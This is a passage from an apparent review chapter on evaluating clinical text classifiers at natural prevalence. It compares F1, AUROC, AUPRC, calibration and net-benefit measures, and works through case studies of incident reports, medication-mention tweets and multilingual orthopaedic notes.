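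The data used to set the threshold also need to be at natural prevalence. Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers*, chose, for each finding, the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a separate tuning set. On a balanced tuning set, the same procedure would have picked a threshold that was too low for the clinic. They also trained on five random splits of each dataset, using one image per patient. The results varied more between splits for the rarest findings, so a classifier tested on a single split can score well or badly on a rare finding by chance.

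### What the averages of F1 hide

Macro-F1 weights every class equally, while weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the texts. Micro-F1 pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives from all classes before calculating F1, and it equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label.

The incident-report classifier from the previous section, which sorted reports into falls (60%), medication errors (38%) and patient mix-ups (2%), shows the difference. Suppose the developer removes the "mix-up" label, so the software uses its next choice instead. Suppose also that this choice is right for every fall and medication error it used to label a mix-up, and that the true mix-ups are split evenly between the other two labels.

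| Measure | With the mix-up label | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Micro-F1 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| F1 for mix-ups | 0.35 | 0 |

Micro-F1 and weighted F1 both improve when the classifier can no longer detect the most dangerous kind of incident. Macro-F1 falls, as it should, but it doesn't show which class is failing, and in a random sample of 1,000 reports a third of it would depend on about 20 reports of mix-ups. The F1, precision and recall of each class, listed with its number of true cases, are more informative than any of the averages.

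F1 can also make a useless model look good on a balanced set. A model that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67, because its precision is 50% and its sensitivity is 100%. A model that finds half the cases with no false alarms also has an F1 of 0.67. At 1% prevalence, the first model's F1 drops to 0.02, while the second's stays at 0.67.

Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 measures on two criteria. A measure meets the first if it is proper, meaning that no set of probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct ones. It meets the second if it reflects only statistical performance, or if it goes further and properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both. They illustrated this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It underestimated the risk in a group of 894 women, so they corrected its probabilities.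 All the strictly proper measures then improved, but accuracy and F1 got markedly worse at the usual 10% threshold, so a team choosing its model by F1 would have kept the uncorrected probabilities.

### AUROC and AUPRC for rare classes

Researchers have argued for a decade over whether to judge a classifier for a rare condition by AUROC, which does not change with prevalence, or by AUPRC, which does. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warned that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data because readers misinterpret specificity. On one set of chest X-rays, Mosquera and colleagues' model had similar AUROCs for oedema (0.91) and effusion (0.89) but very different AUPRCs (0.05 and 0.39).

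In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations and a case study to argue that the ROC curve is robust to imbalance and that its critics have misread it. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and does not directly account for true negatives, which usually matter in medicine.

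McDermott and colleagues showed how AUROC and AUPRC differ when they are used to compare models on the same data. Swapping a case with the non-case ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises AUPRC more near the top, whether or not the classes are balanced. For example, suppose six notes are ranked from highest to lowest score, and the true cases are second and fifth. AUROC is 0.50, and average precision, the usual estimate of AUPRC, is 0.45. Moving the second-place case to first raises AUROC to 0.625 and average precision to 0.70. Moving the fifth-place case to fourth instead also raises AUROC to 0.625, but raises average precision only to 0.50.

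The choice therefore depends on what the clinic does with the list. If a nurse has time to read only the 50 highest-scoring notes each week, mistakes near the top matter most and AUPRC is a reasonable guide. If the clinic wants to miss as few cancers as possible, the mistakes that matter are the cancers with low scores, and AUPRC gives those the least weight. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for that purpose, and for comparing models when nobody yet knows how they will be used.

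They also found that selecting models by AUPRC can be unfair to patient groups with lower prevalence. In a simulation with two groups, at 5% and 1% prevalence, it favoured the higher-prevalence group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it lowered the other group's AUROC. The effect was mild on four real datasets, though it grew with the difference in prevalence. This is a good reason not to select a text classifier by pooled AUPRC if it will serve several hospitals or languages with different class mixes.

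McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is simply better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Mosquera's oedema example still matters, because a person using the detector would face far more false alarms. A table of sensitivity and precision at the working threshold, with precision calculated at the clinic's prevalence, would show this more plainly than an area under a curve. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a report on a competition to detect early abnormal growths in Barrett's oesophagus, notes that the areas under the curves do not reflect the workload from false positives. It is sensible to report AUROC for ranking and the table for workload.

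If AUPRC is reported, the way it is calculated matters. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) uses average precision, which computes the area as a sum of steps, because joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines overestimates the area. Mosquera and colleagues used straight lines, so their figures are not strictly comparable with average precision figures.

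### Scoring the probabilities themselves

AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave both unchanged, but no patient would then reach a 10% threshold. A clinic that acts on the probabilities also needs to measure how well they match observed disease rates.

ECE is the most common choice, but it depends on how the evaluator bins the predictions, and errors can cancel within a bin. Suppose one bin contains 50 notes scored 0.6, of which 80% are cases, and 50 notes scored 0.8, of which 60% are. The average score is 0.7 and 70% of the notes are cases, so the bin contributes no error, even though the model ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a calibration plot with a smooth curve and confidence intervals. They also describe a simpler check, which divides the number of observed cases by the sum of the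 model's predicted probabilities. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. A model trained on balanced data and tested at low prevalence will usually have a ratio far below 1.

Proper scoring rules do not require grouping the predictions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Both are strictly proper, meaning that only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score.

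For rare classes, a Brier score can look good even when the model is useless. Mosquera and colleagues note that a model giving every image a probability of zero would have a Brier score of 0.01 at 1% prevalence, close to a perfect 0. One remedy is the scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to that of a model that always predicts the prevalence. A useless model then scores about 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

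Mosquera and colleagues suggest another remedy, the Balanced Brier score, which adds the average squared error among the cases to that among the non-cases. It penalizes the all-zero model, which scores 1. However, at 1% prevalence, a model that gave every text the correct average risk of 1% would score 0.98, while one that gave every text 50% would score 0.50 and appear better. The score favors probabilities suited to a balanced population, so it is useful for finding weakness on the rare class but a poor test of the probabilities a clinic will use.

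### Net benefit

None of these measures shows whether using the classifier is better than not using it. Net benefit does, by putting true and false flags on one scale. It starts from a trade-off that the clinic states in advance: how many false alarms it would accept to find one case. If the answer is nine, each false flag costs a ninth of a true one, which corresponds to acting on any risk above 10%. In general, for a threshold *t*,

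net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The evaluator compares a classifier's net benefit with that of two simple alternatives, reading every note and reading none, which has a net benefit of zero. The classifier that flagged 600 of 10,000 notes found an estimated 180 cases, with 420 false flags and 47 missed cases. The table gives its net benefit in true cases per 10,000 notes.

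| False alarms accepted per case found | Read the flagged notes | Read every note |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 133 | −859 |
| 99 | 176 | 128 |
| 199 | 178 | 178 |
| 399 | 179 | 203 |

The classifier is worth using unless the clinic is willing to read more than about 199 non-cases to find one more case. If it is, it should read every note or lower the threshold. The break-even figure is the ratio of non-cases to cases among the unflagged notes, so it is as uncertain as the estimate of 2 in 400.

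ADNEX shows why a model's net benefit should be compared with that of treating everyone. It separates benign and malignant tumours well, with an AUROC of 0.91, and its net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.44. By the published counts, giving every woman the more extensive surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43, because nearly half of them had cancer and the threshold counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as unnecessary surgery.

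### Averaging over the prevalences a clinic might meet

Net benefit at one prevalence and one threshold is still a narrow test if the class mix is uncertain or varies between sites. In 2025, Flores and colleagues, an MIT-led group, proposed a score that covers a range of values.

Their method first adjusts the scores for prevalence. It converts the model's score for each text to odds, divides by the odds of a case in the test data, and multiplies by the odds at the new prevalence. In the previous section, this calculation turned a score of 0.8 on a balanced set into 31% at 10% prevalence; at 2% prevalence it gives 7.5%. Here the adjustment is part of the evaluation, and a later section covers correcting a deployed model in the same way.

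The evaluator then weights each type of error by its harm. In the syphilis example that Flores and colleagues use, a missed infection is 10 to 100 times as harmful as unnecessary treatment, and they set the ratio at 30. At that ratio, a doctor should treat any patient whose probability of infection is above 1/31, or about 3.2%. The model gets one point for each infected patient it would treat and 1/30 of a point for each uninfected patient it would leave untreated.

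Finally, the evaluator chooses the lowest and highest plausible prevalence, perhaps by asking clinicians, and averages the points over that range. The average is weighted evenly in log odds because prevalence can differ between populations by factors of ten. For a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, for example, prevalences below 1 in 1,000 get about half the weight.

As the assumed prevalence rises, the adjusted probability of each patient rises with it, and at some point it crosses the 3.2% line. For a range of 0.5% to 5%, three scores on a balanced test set would work out as follows:

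| Score | Prevalence above which the model says "treat" | If the patient is infected | If the patient is not infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7.2% | Missed throughout the range | Correct throughout |
| 0.80 | 0.83% | Missed below 0.83%, found above it | Correct only below 0.83% |
| 0.99 | 0.03% | Found throughout | False alarm throughout |

The classifier earns points on an infected patient for the part of the prevalence range above the crossing point, and on an uninfected patient for the part below it. Adding up these points, with each class weighted by its share at each prevalence, gives a logarithm of the classifier's score, cut off at both ends of the range, so Flores and colleagues call their measure a clipped log score. A score of 0.999 earns no more points than a score of 0.99 because both lead to the same decision at every prevalence in the range. The ordinary log score has no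 such limits and effectively averages over all prevalences, including unrealistic ones.

The result, like net benefit, is in units of true positives. Each text has its own loss, so an analyst can get confidence intervals by resampling the losses without rerunning the model.

Flores and colleagues applied the approach to predictions of death in intensive care. In a public sample of American patients, accuracy and AUROC were higher for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. At equal death rates, however, accuracy was consistently lower for African American patients, so their apparent advantage in accuracy came entirely from the difference in death rates. The model ranked these patients well, but its probabilities for them were badly miscalibrated. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to generalise from.

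The proposal suits the problem of moving a classifier because it combines calibration, costs and uncertain prevalence in one interpretable number. Its main weakness, shared with the forecasts in the previous section, is the assumption that only the class proportions change. The evaluator also has to fix the cost ratio in advance. Letting the ratio vary too leads to formulas that Flores and colleagues call opaque and slow to compute.

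### What reporting guidelines ask for

Two recent guidelines cover most studies of clinical text classifiers. Neither requires researchers to test at natural prevalence, but both call for enough detail to tell whether they did.

Collins and colleagues ask authors to describe how representative their data are and to justify the sample size, separately for development and testing. Authors who used methods to deal with class imbalance should explain why and how, and report any later recalibration. They should also report the number of participants with and without the outcome, so that readers can calculate the prevalence. They should compare the distribution of the outcome in the test and development data, and report performance with confidence intervals. Collins and colleagues stress that their checklist covers what to report and does not prescribe how to build or test a model.

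*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added or changed 18 items in an earlier checklist. Under the new version, authors should state whether the distribution of the condition in their datasets matches the one expected in the population where the test will be used. They should also state whether participants formed a consecutive, random or convenience series, how they handled indeterminate results, and which other diagnoses the people without the condition had. A paper that follows these items would give readers the full confusion table and some idea of how hard its non-cases were to distinguish from cases.

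Completing a reporting checklist does not guarantee a good test set. One completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* lists two passages of the study's paper for the item on the distribution of the condition, but the line for the intended sample size is blank.

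## What happened when classifiers were tested in both settings

The forecasts in the previous sections assume that the texts within each class stay the same when a classifier is used outside its benchmark. A few research teams have scored the same classifier on both a balanced set and text in natural proportions, which shows how well that assumption holds. The clearest case is *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports* (Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2017), a study of hospital incident reports that includes enough figures to reconstruct most of the counts.

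### Australian incident reports

Staff in one Australian state filed 137,522 incident reports in 2011. From 6,000 of these, Wang and colleagues built two balanced sets. The first had 260 reports for each of ten incident types, such as falls, medication problems and infections, plus 260 reports on other subjects. The second had 290 reports at each of four severity levels, from extreme to low risk. Three experts checked the type labels, and trained local managers had confirmed the severity ratings.

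The 6,000 reports can't be a purely random sample, although the paper describes them as random. Fewer than 1% of the reports in the natural-prevalence sets concern a deteriorating patient, so a random 6,000 would contain fewer than 60 of them, and the researchers had at least 261. They must have sought out rare reports, but they don't say how.

Their classifier is an older kind that records only which words occur in a report. For each pair of classes, a support vector machine (a method that finds a boundary between two groups) picks the class the report resembles more. A chain of these decisions eliminates one class at a time until one remains.

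The researchers tested the classifier three times. The first test was balanced, with 26 reports of each type and 29 at each severity level. The second used other reports from the same state system, 444 for type and 4,837 for severity, in their natural proportions. The third used about 6,000 reports from a teaching hospital with different reporting software.

The classifier found extreme-risk reports about equally often in all three tests, but its precision collapsed in the last two:

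| | Balanced | State system, natural | Teaching hospital, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-risk reports | 29 of 116 | 25 of 4,837 | 23 of 5,950 |
| Found | 24 (83%) | 21 (84%) | 19 (83%) |
| False alarms | 2 | about 166 | about 260 |
| False-positive rate | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Precision | 92.3% | 11.2% | 6.8% |

The false alarm counts follow from the published percentages. In the state set, the classifier flagged 84% of the 25 extreme-risk reports, or 21. Those 21 made up 11.2% of about 187 flags, so about 166 of the 4,812 other reports were false alarms. The same steps give the hospital's figure. The classifier left more than 95% of the other reports unflagged in both places, but there were about 190 other reports for each extreme-risk report in the state set and about 260 at the hospital.

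Prevalence therefore explains nearly all of the fall in precision. At the hospital's error rates, precision would have been 86% if a quarter of its reports had been extreme-risk, as in the balanced set. Applying the balanced set's error rates at the prevalence of the other two sets gives an expected precision of 16% for the state set and 12% for the hospital. Actual precision was somewhat lower because the false-positive rate was somewhat higher than in the balanced set. That difference may be due to chance, since the balanced set's rate is based on two false positives among 87 reports and has a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 8%.

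At the state's volume of about 133,000 reports a year, the classifier would flag about 99 a week as extreme risk, of which 11 would be real. Many of the false alarms contained worrying words in harmless contexts, such as a problem with a death certificate. Most described near misses or incidents with minor consequences. Wang and colleagues think a hospital system could accept this many false alarms, because experts investigate every extreme-risk incident anyway and would soon dismiss a false one.

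Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct. While checking errors, the researchers found 18 patient deaths that human raters had failed to mark as extreme-risk. If all 18 were among the reports flagged in the state set, precision there would be about 21% instead of 11%. With only 25 known cases among thousands of reports, a few labelling mistakes can change precision greatly.

The change in prevalence doesn't explain the results for the more common severity levels. The micro-averaged F-score over all four levels, which equals accuracy, fell from 62.9% on the balanced set to 50.1% on the state set. If recall at each level had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen to about 65%, because low-risk reports make up 52% of the state set and the classifier found 83% of low-risk reports in the balanced set. In the state set it found only 62% of them, and its recall for medium-risk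 reports also slipped. The balanced set had only 29 reports per level, so chance could explain some of the drop in recall, but probably not all of it.

### Common and rare incident types

For incident type, the main F-score, which is also the accuracy, was 78.3% on the balanced set, 73.9% on the state set and 68.5% at the teaching hospital. Macro-F1 fell much more, from 0.78 on the balanced set to 0.63 on the state set and 0.51 at the teaching hospital. The table shows recall and precision for eight of the eleven classes, with the number of reports in each class in the two natural sets.

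| Type | Reports, state / hospital | Recall, balanced | Recall, state | Recall, hospital | Precision, balanced | Precision, state | Precision, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 90 / 872 | 96% | 96% | 91% | 83% | 97% | 87% |
| Medications | 68 / 1,053 | 77% | 81% | 81% | 77% | 92% | 79% |
| Blood products | 5 / 59 | 81% | 100% | 83% | 95% | 63% | 43% |
| Infection | 6 / 22 | 92% | 83% | 41% | 89% | 38% | 13% |
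| Clinical handover | 7 / 87 | 81% | 71% | 38% | 66% | 19% | 14% |
| Patient identification | 7 / 86 | 85% | 71% | 23% | 61% | 25% | 44% |
| Deteriorating patient | 1 / 14 | 92% | 100% | 21% | 86% | 25% | 18% |
| Others | 148 / 2,878 | 31% | 55% | 57% | 50% | 85% | 87% |

In the state set, results for the rare types were close to what the arithmetic predicts. The classifier found five of the six infection reports, but eight false alarms among the 438 other reports reduced precision to 38%. Accuracy was harder to predict from the balanced set. The balanced recalls implied a fall to 67%, but accuracy was 73.9%. Most of the difference comes from the "others" class, which makes up a third of the state set. The balanced set had 26 reports in that class, of which the classifier identified 8, so the accuracy forecast depended heavily on a few reports.

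At the teaching hospital, recall for four rare types fell by half or more. Label shift alone doesn't change recall, so something else differed. Wang and colleagues suggest small differences in terminology and style, but ambiguous labels may explain more of the drop. About 30% of all reports, and 62% of patient identification reports, could belong to more than one type. For example, a report of one patient's label on another patient's specimen concerns both identification and documentation, but the classifier could assign only one type.

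A follow-up, *Can Unified Medical Language System–based semantic representation improve automated identification...?* (Wang, Coiera and Magrabi, 2020), supports that explanation. It cites results from a classifier that could assign two types and got credit for matching either. Using words alone, as before, this classifier had an F-score of 56% for patient identification at the teaching hospital, compared with 31% for the one that could choose only one type. For clinical handover, the score rose from 21% to 35%. The classifiers also differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

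The 2020 study's own classifier replaced words with concepts from a large medical thesaurus, which groups different names for the same thing. Its extreme-risk F-score was 87% on the balanced set, 26% on the state set and 51% at the hospital. (The abstract's figure of 49.6% for the hospital is the average over all four severity levels.) With an F-score of 51%, the classifier raised at most about 45 false alarms at the hospital, even if it found all 23 extreme-risk reports. That is a false-positive rate of at most 0.8%, compared with 4.4% for the earlier classifier. On the state set, the rate could still have been as high as 3%. The improvement was much larger at the hospital, which is odd because the training reports came from the state system.

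The most recent study of these three test sets, *Assessing the transferability of BERT to patient safety* (2025), uses BERT, the small language model from the suicide-risk example. It reports F-scores above 89% for incident type on all three sets. That is a substantial result on the teaching hospital's 6,000 reports, where the word-based classifier had reached only 68.5%. The state set is weaker evidence because only 26 of its 444 reports belong to the five rarest types, so a classifier could miss all 26 and still label 94% of the set correctly.

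For severity, the abstract reports F-score improvements of 3.6% to 19.7% at the medium and low levels. It doesn't give precision for extreme-risk reports, the figure a hospital would want first. Based on the state set's counts, a classifier with 84% recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.44% for half its flags to be correct, an eighth of the 2017 classifier's rate.

### Tweets that mention medicines

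Public health researchers search social media for people's experiences with medicines, but almost no tweets mention one. *Deep Neural Networks Ensemble for Detecting Medication Mentions in Tweets* (Weissenbacher, Sarker and colleagues, 2019) reports that 258 of 98,959 tweets, or 0.26%, mentioned a medicine or dietary supplement. The sample was every tweet that 113 women posted while pregnant, and annotators needed about two and a half hours to read each woman's posts.

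To train their classifier, Kusuri, the researchers first built a balanced corpus of 15,005 tweets from a collection of 421.5 million. They ran four rough detectors over the collection, including a dictionary of drug names and a list of likely misspellings. They treated tweets picked out by at least two detectors as probable positives and tweets picked out by only one as probable negatives, and two annotators then labelled them all. This method deliberately selected negatives that were hard to classify. Many contained a word that looks like a medicine, such as "Lyrica", which is an epilepsy drug but on Twitter usually means the singer Lyrica Anderson.

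Kusuri's core averages the predictions of nine neural networks. On the balanced test set, it had a precision of 95.1%, a recall of 92.5% and an F1 of 93.7%. On the 98,959 natural tweets, the same networks had a precision of 10.5% and an F1 of 18.7%. They found 217 of the 258 mentions and produced 1,844 false positives.

Weissenbacher and colleagues blame the balanced, medically flavoured training tweets, which made the networks overreact to words such as "overdose" in other contexts. That may be true, but the networks wrongly flagged only 1.9% of negatives on the natural set, compared with about 136 of 2,530 (5.4%) on the balanced set, because most natural tweets have nothing to do with health and are easy to reject. At the balanced set's error rates, precision would have been about 4%, so the formula from the earlier section underestimated precision here. They also say that no evaluation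 on a balanced corpus can indicate performance in a larger study. That goes a little too far, since the balanced error rates forecast an F1 of 0.08 on the natural set, which would have been ample warning.

Recall fell from 92.5% to 84.1%, a larger drop than chance would explain with 258 positives. All the balanced positives had matched the detectors, so these positives favoured medicines already in the dictionary. The bias is clearer when the dictionary and misspelling list are used on their own, as their recall fell from 88.5% to 67.1%.

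The full Kusuri system runs the four detectors first and passes only the tweets they accept to the networks. On the natural tweets, its F1 was 76.3% and its precision was 95.3%. These figures imply that the filter cut false alarms from 1,844 to about 8, and true finds from 217 to about 164. It works so well partly because it restores something like the benchmark's class mix. The dictionary and misspelling list together pick out about 324 tweets, and just over half of them mention a medicine. As in training, the networks then have to distinguish between tweets that all look medical. However, the filter lowers recall because it discards about a third of the mentions before they reach the networks.

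The journal version, *Deep neural networks ensemble for detecting medication mentions in tweets* (Weissenbacher, Sarker and colleagues, 2019), reports a higher F1 of 78.8%. However, it uses 70% of the natural tweets for training, so it doesn't directly test a move from balanced to natural data. The remaining 30% contain only 77 medication mentions.

### How a competition changed its data

The same group ran a competition on this task in 2018, as part of the Social Media Mining for Health (SMM4H) series. Eleven teams took part, using the balanced tweets, and the best system had an F1 of 91.8%. Three years later the group set the problem again for another competition, BioCreative VII, described in *Automatic Extraction of Medication Mentions from Tweets* (Weissenbacher, O'Connor and colleagues, 2023). This time the data were the posts of 212 pregnant women, in which 442 of 181,607 tweets mentioned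 a medicine. Teams could also train on the old balanced tweets.

The best two of the 16 teams reached an F1 of 0.804. This score isn't directly comparable with the 91.8%, because in the new task teams also had to find the exact words that name the medicine. If a partial overlap counts as correct, the winner's score is 0.838.

The organisers also released a baseline that shows balanced data can still be useful. A dictionary search alone had a recall of 0.756 and a precision of 0.253. Adding a BERT model, trained on the balanced tweets to filter out false matches, raised precision to 0.875 and lowered recall only to 0.728. The combination had an F1 of 0.795 for deciding whether a tweet mentions a medicine. Many of the teams concentrated on training methods for such rare examples, which the section on choosing a training mix covers.

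The new test set has only 131 positive tweets, so a recall of 0.81 is uncertain by about seven points either way. The organisers also divided the data by tweet and not by person, so most women probably have posts in both the training and test sets. A classifier can then learn that one woman often writes about a particular medicine, which would not help it with tweets from someone new. The natural set is still the right kind of test, because false alarms add up when few tweets are positive. A system with the false-alarm rate of Kusuri's networks on the balanced test would have wrongly flagged almost 3,000 tweets here.

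### Orthopaedic notes in three languages

Ali and colleagues compared classifiers on the balanced and natural-prevalence notes described in the first section. One of the six categories, "unknown", is for notes with too little evidence for any other. The table gives each category's share of the natural-prevalence notes.

| Category | Balanced | English | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal | 16.7% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 56.4% |
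| Musculoskeletal | 16.7% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 13.6% |
| Bone | 16.7% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Hip | 16.7% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 4.7% |
| Other | 16.7% | 8.9% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| Unknown | 16.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Shift from balanced | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The last row uses a measure that Ali and colleagues define:

shift = ½ × sum over categories of |natural share − balanced share|

The shift between two class mixes is the fraction of notes that would have to change category to turn one mix into the other. About 39% of the English notes would have to change category to make the six categories equal, a shift of about 0.39. The largest possible shift from an even mix of six categories is 0.83. The shift between the English and Punjabi notes is 0.54, so a hospital that moved a classifier from its English notes to its Punjabi ones would face a bigger change in class mix than one that moved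 a classifier from a balanced benchmark to either set.

Some of the raw counts look strange for records that reflect who came to the clinic. The English and Hindi sets each have exactly 8,236 musculoskeletal notes, the English and Punjabi sets each have 6,112 bone notes and 4,013 "other" notes, and the Hindi and Punjabi sets each total exactly 45,000. Some kind of quota is a likelier explanation than coincidence, although the paper describes only cleaning steps such as removing duplicates. The "natural" proportions may therefore be partly artificial.

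The researchers fine-tuned five language models, including their own, IndicBERT-HPA. It adds small layers for Hindi and Punjabi to IndicBERT, a model pretrained on Indian languages. The scores are averages over the three languages.

| Model | Macro-F1, balanced | Macro-F1, natural | ECE, balanced | ECE, natural | AUROC, balanced | AUROC, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicBERT-HPA | 0.818 | 0.879 | 0.112 | 0.077 | 0.930 | 0.894 |
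| DistilBERT | 0.765 | 0.678 | 0.035 | 0.097 | 0.915 | 0.785 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 0.753 | 0.762 | 0.003 | 0.096 | 0.900 | 0.788 |
| IndicBERT | 0.594 | 0.724 | 0.003 | 0.082 | 0.473 | 0.831 |
| mDeBERTa | 0.368 | 0.746 | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.476 | 0.796 |

Ali and colleagues trained every model afresh on each dataset, using 70% of the notes for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. Four models scored higher on the natural data and one scored lower, but these differences don't show how a trained model would perform if moved from one setting to the other. The natural training set had about 94,500 notes, compared with 12,600 in the balanced one. It also had more examples of every category in every language, including the rarest. A higher score could come from the extra data, the different test notes or both.

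The calibration figures have the same problem. XLM-RoBERTa's ECE rose from 0.003 to 0.096, but a wrong prior doesn't explain the rise, because the training and test notes had the same class mix within each setting. The 0.003 is also suspiciously low. Each language's balanced test set had 900 notes, and with the usual ten or so bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.02 by chance on a set that size.

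DistilBERT's decline is also hard to attribute to prevalence. All of it came from Hindi and Punjabi, while its English macro-F1 rose slightly. In Hindi, where hip complaints make up over half the natural notes, its recall for them fell from 85% to 74%, even though training on more of a class normally makes a model more likely to predict it.

### Why the orthopaedic scores are hard to trust

The strongest reason for doubt comes from three open chat models, each with seven billion parameters, that had no training on these notes. Ali and colleagues used the same models and written instructions in both settings, so this part of the study is the closest to a transfer test. Recall averaged over the six categories should therefore have held steady, but it rose from 26% to 64% for DeepSeek, from 22% to 52% for Mistral and from 20% to 61% for Zephyr.

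The notes within each category can hardly have differed that much between the two sets. The researchers say they made the balanced set by selecting 1,000 notes from each category, apparently from the same cleaned records. The English set has only 1,089 "unknown" notes, so nearly all of them would be in both.

Zephyr's results on the balanced data suggest one cause, which is that the untrained models may have been given different sets of labels in the two settings. Its figures for Hindi and Punjabi are identical, with an accuracy of 20.28%, a mean recall of 20.00% and a mean precision of 4.06%. A model that gives every note the same label has a mean recall of one divided by the number of categories, and a mean precision equal to its accuracy divided by that number. Both calculations point to five categories, not six. The researchers also used one of the two macro-F1 formulas that Opitz distinguished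 for the untrained models and the other for the fine-tuned models, so the F1 scores are not strictly comparable.

Several other results are inconsistent. On the balanced Hindi notes, IndicBERT had a recall of 72% and a precision of 66% for spinal complaints, but an AUROC of 0.468, which is worse than guessing. Its labels alone, treated as scores of 1 or 0, would give an AUROC of 0.82, and the probabilities behind those labels are unlikely to rank the notes so much worse. mDeBERTa shows the same pattern in every category.

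XLM-RoBERTa's results on the natural English notes contain a more obvious contradiction. Multiplying a category's true share of the notes by the model's recall and dividing by its precision gives the share of notes that the model assigned to that category. Every note gets one label, so the six assigned shares must add up to 100%, but they add up to 82%.

The best model, IndicBERT-HPA, classified 87.9% of the natural test notes correctly, but only 71.5% of a random sample of 5,000 of them. Ali and colleagues used the sample to test rules for passing uncertain notes to a clinician. Accuracy on a random sample of that size should be within about one percentage point of accuracy on the full set. They ask readers not to treat the lower figure as a replacement for the higher one, but they don't explain the gap.

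The study's question is still reasonable, and the class counts are useful if the quotas have an innocent explanation. A real transfer test would take little extra work. The researchers could take the models they trained on balanced notes and test them on the natural test set, after removing any notes that were also in the balanced training set.

### Forecasts and results side by side

For the incident reports and tweets, the same classifier was tested in both settings, so the forecast can be compared with the result. The forecast in the table combines the sensitivity and false-positive rate from the balanced set with the prevalence in the natural set.

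| Task | Sensitivity, balanced → natural | False-positive rate, balanced → natural | Precision, balanced | Precision, forecast | Precision, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-risk reports, same state system | 83% → 84% | 2.3% → 3.5% | 92% | 16% | 11% |
| Extreme-risk reports, teaching hospital | 83% → 83% | 2.3% → 4.4% | 92% | 12% | 7% |
| Infection reports, teaching hospital | 92% → 41% | 1.2% → 1.0% | 89% | 23% | 13% |
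| Patient identification reports, teaching hospital | 85% → 23% | 5.4% → 0.4% | 61% | 19% | 44% |
| Tweets mentioning medicines | 93% → 84% | 5.4% → 1.9% | 95% | 4% | 11% |

In four of the five rows, the forecast is far closer to the measured precision than the balanced score is, though it is still too high or too low by a factor of up to about two and a half. The exception is patient identification. The classifier rarely assigned that label at the hospital, so it raised few false alarms but missed most of the real cases.

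The false-positive rate depends on which non-cases the dataset's builders chose. Kusuri's balanced set used deliberately confusing non-cases, so the natural tweets were easier to classify. The incident classifier's balanced set used ordinary reports as non-cases, drawn equally from the other three severity levels, whereas almost all the non-cases at natural prevalence were medium or low risk.

Sensitivity depends more on where the cases come from. It stayed steady for extreme-risk reports even at another hospital, probably because words like "death" and "suicide" mean much the same everywhere, but it fell for infections and patient identification. A team could not have predicted this difference from the balanced scores alone, because the classifier found infections more reliably than extreme-risk reports on the balanced set.

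The natural-prevalence sets are better guides, but they also contain few positive cases. At the hospital, sensitivity was 83% for extreme-risk reports (19 of 23, 95% interval roughly 61% to 95%) and 41% for infections (9 of 22).

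## Finding out whether only the class proportions have changed

When a classifier scores worse on natural text than on its benchmark, the forecast described earlier shows how much of the drop is due to prevalence. Any remaining gap between the forecast and the observed scores comes from a change within classes, differences in how the two sets were labeled, or chance. The next step is to compare each class's recall on the two sets. Label shift alone leaves recall unchanged, so a drop in recall too large to be chance needs another explanation.

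Take the invented incident-report classifier again, tested on 100 balanced reports of each type. Suppose the hospital now labels 5,000 real reports:

| True class | Reports | Correct, forecast | Correct, observed | Recall, balanced | Recall, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,690 | 90% | 90% |
| Medication error | 1,900 | 1,634 | 1,630 | 86% | 86% |
| Mix-up | 100 | 88 | 58 | 88% | 58% |

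Suppose also that the classifier labels 36 of the 42 missed mix-ups as medication errors, and that its other errors are close to the forecast. Macro-F1 was 0.88 on the balanced set, and at the hospital it is 0.68 against a forecast of 0.72, so the class mix explains 0.16 of the 0.20 fall. The other 0.04 comes mainly from lower recall on mix-ups. The 95% interval for that recall is about 48% to 68% at the hospital and 80% to 94% on the benchmark, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Accuracy is 87.6% against a forecast of 88.4%, so it would barely have revealed the problem.

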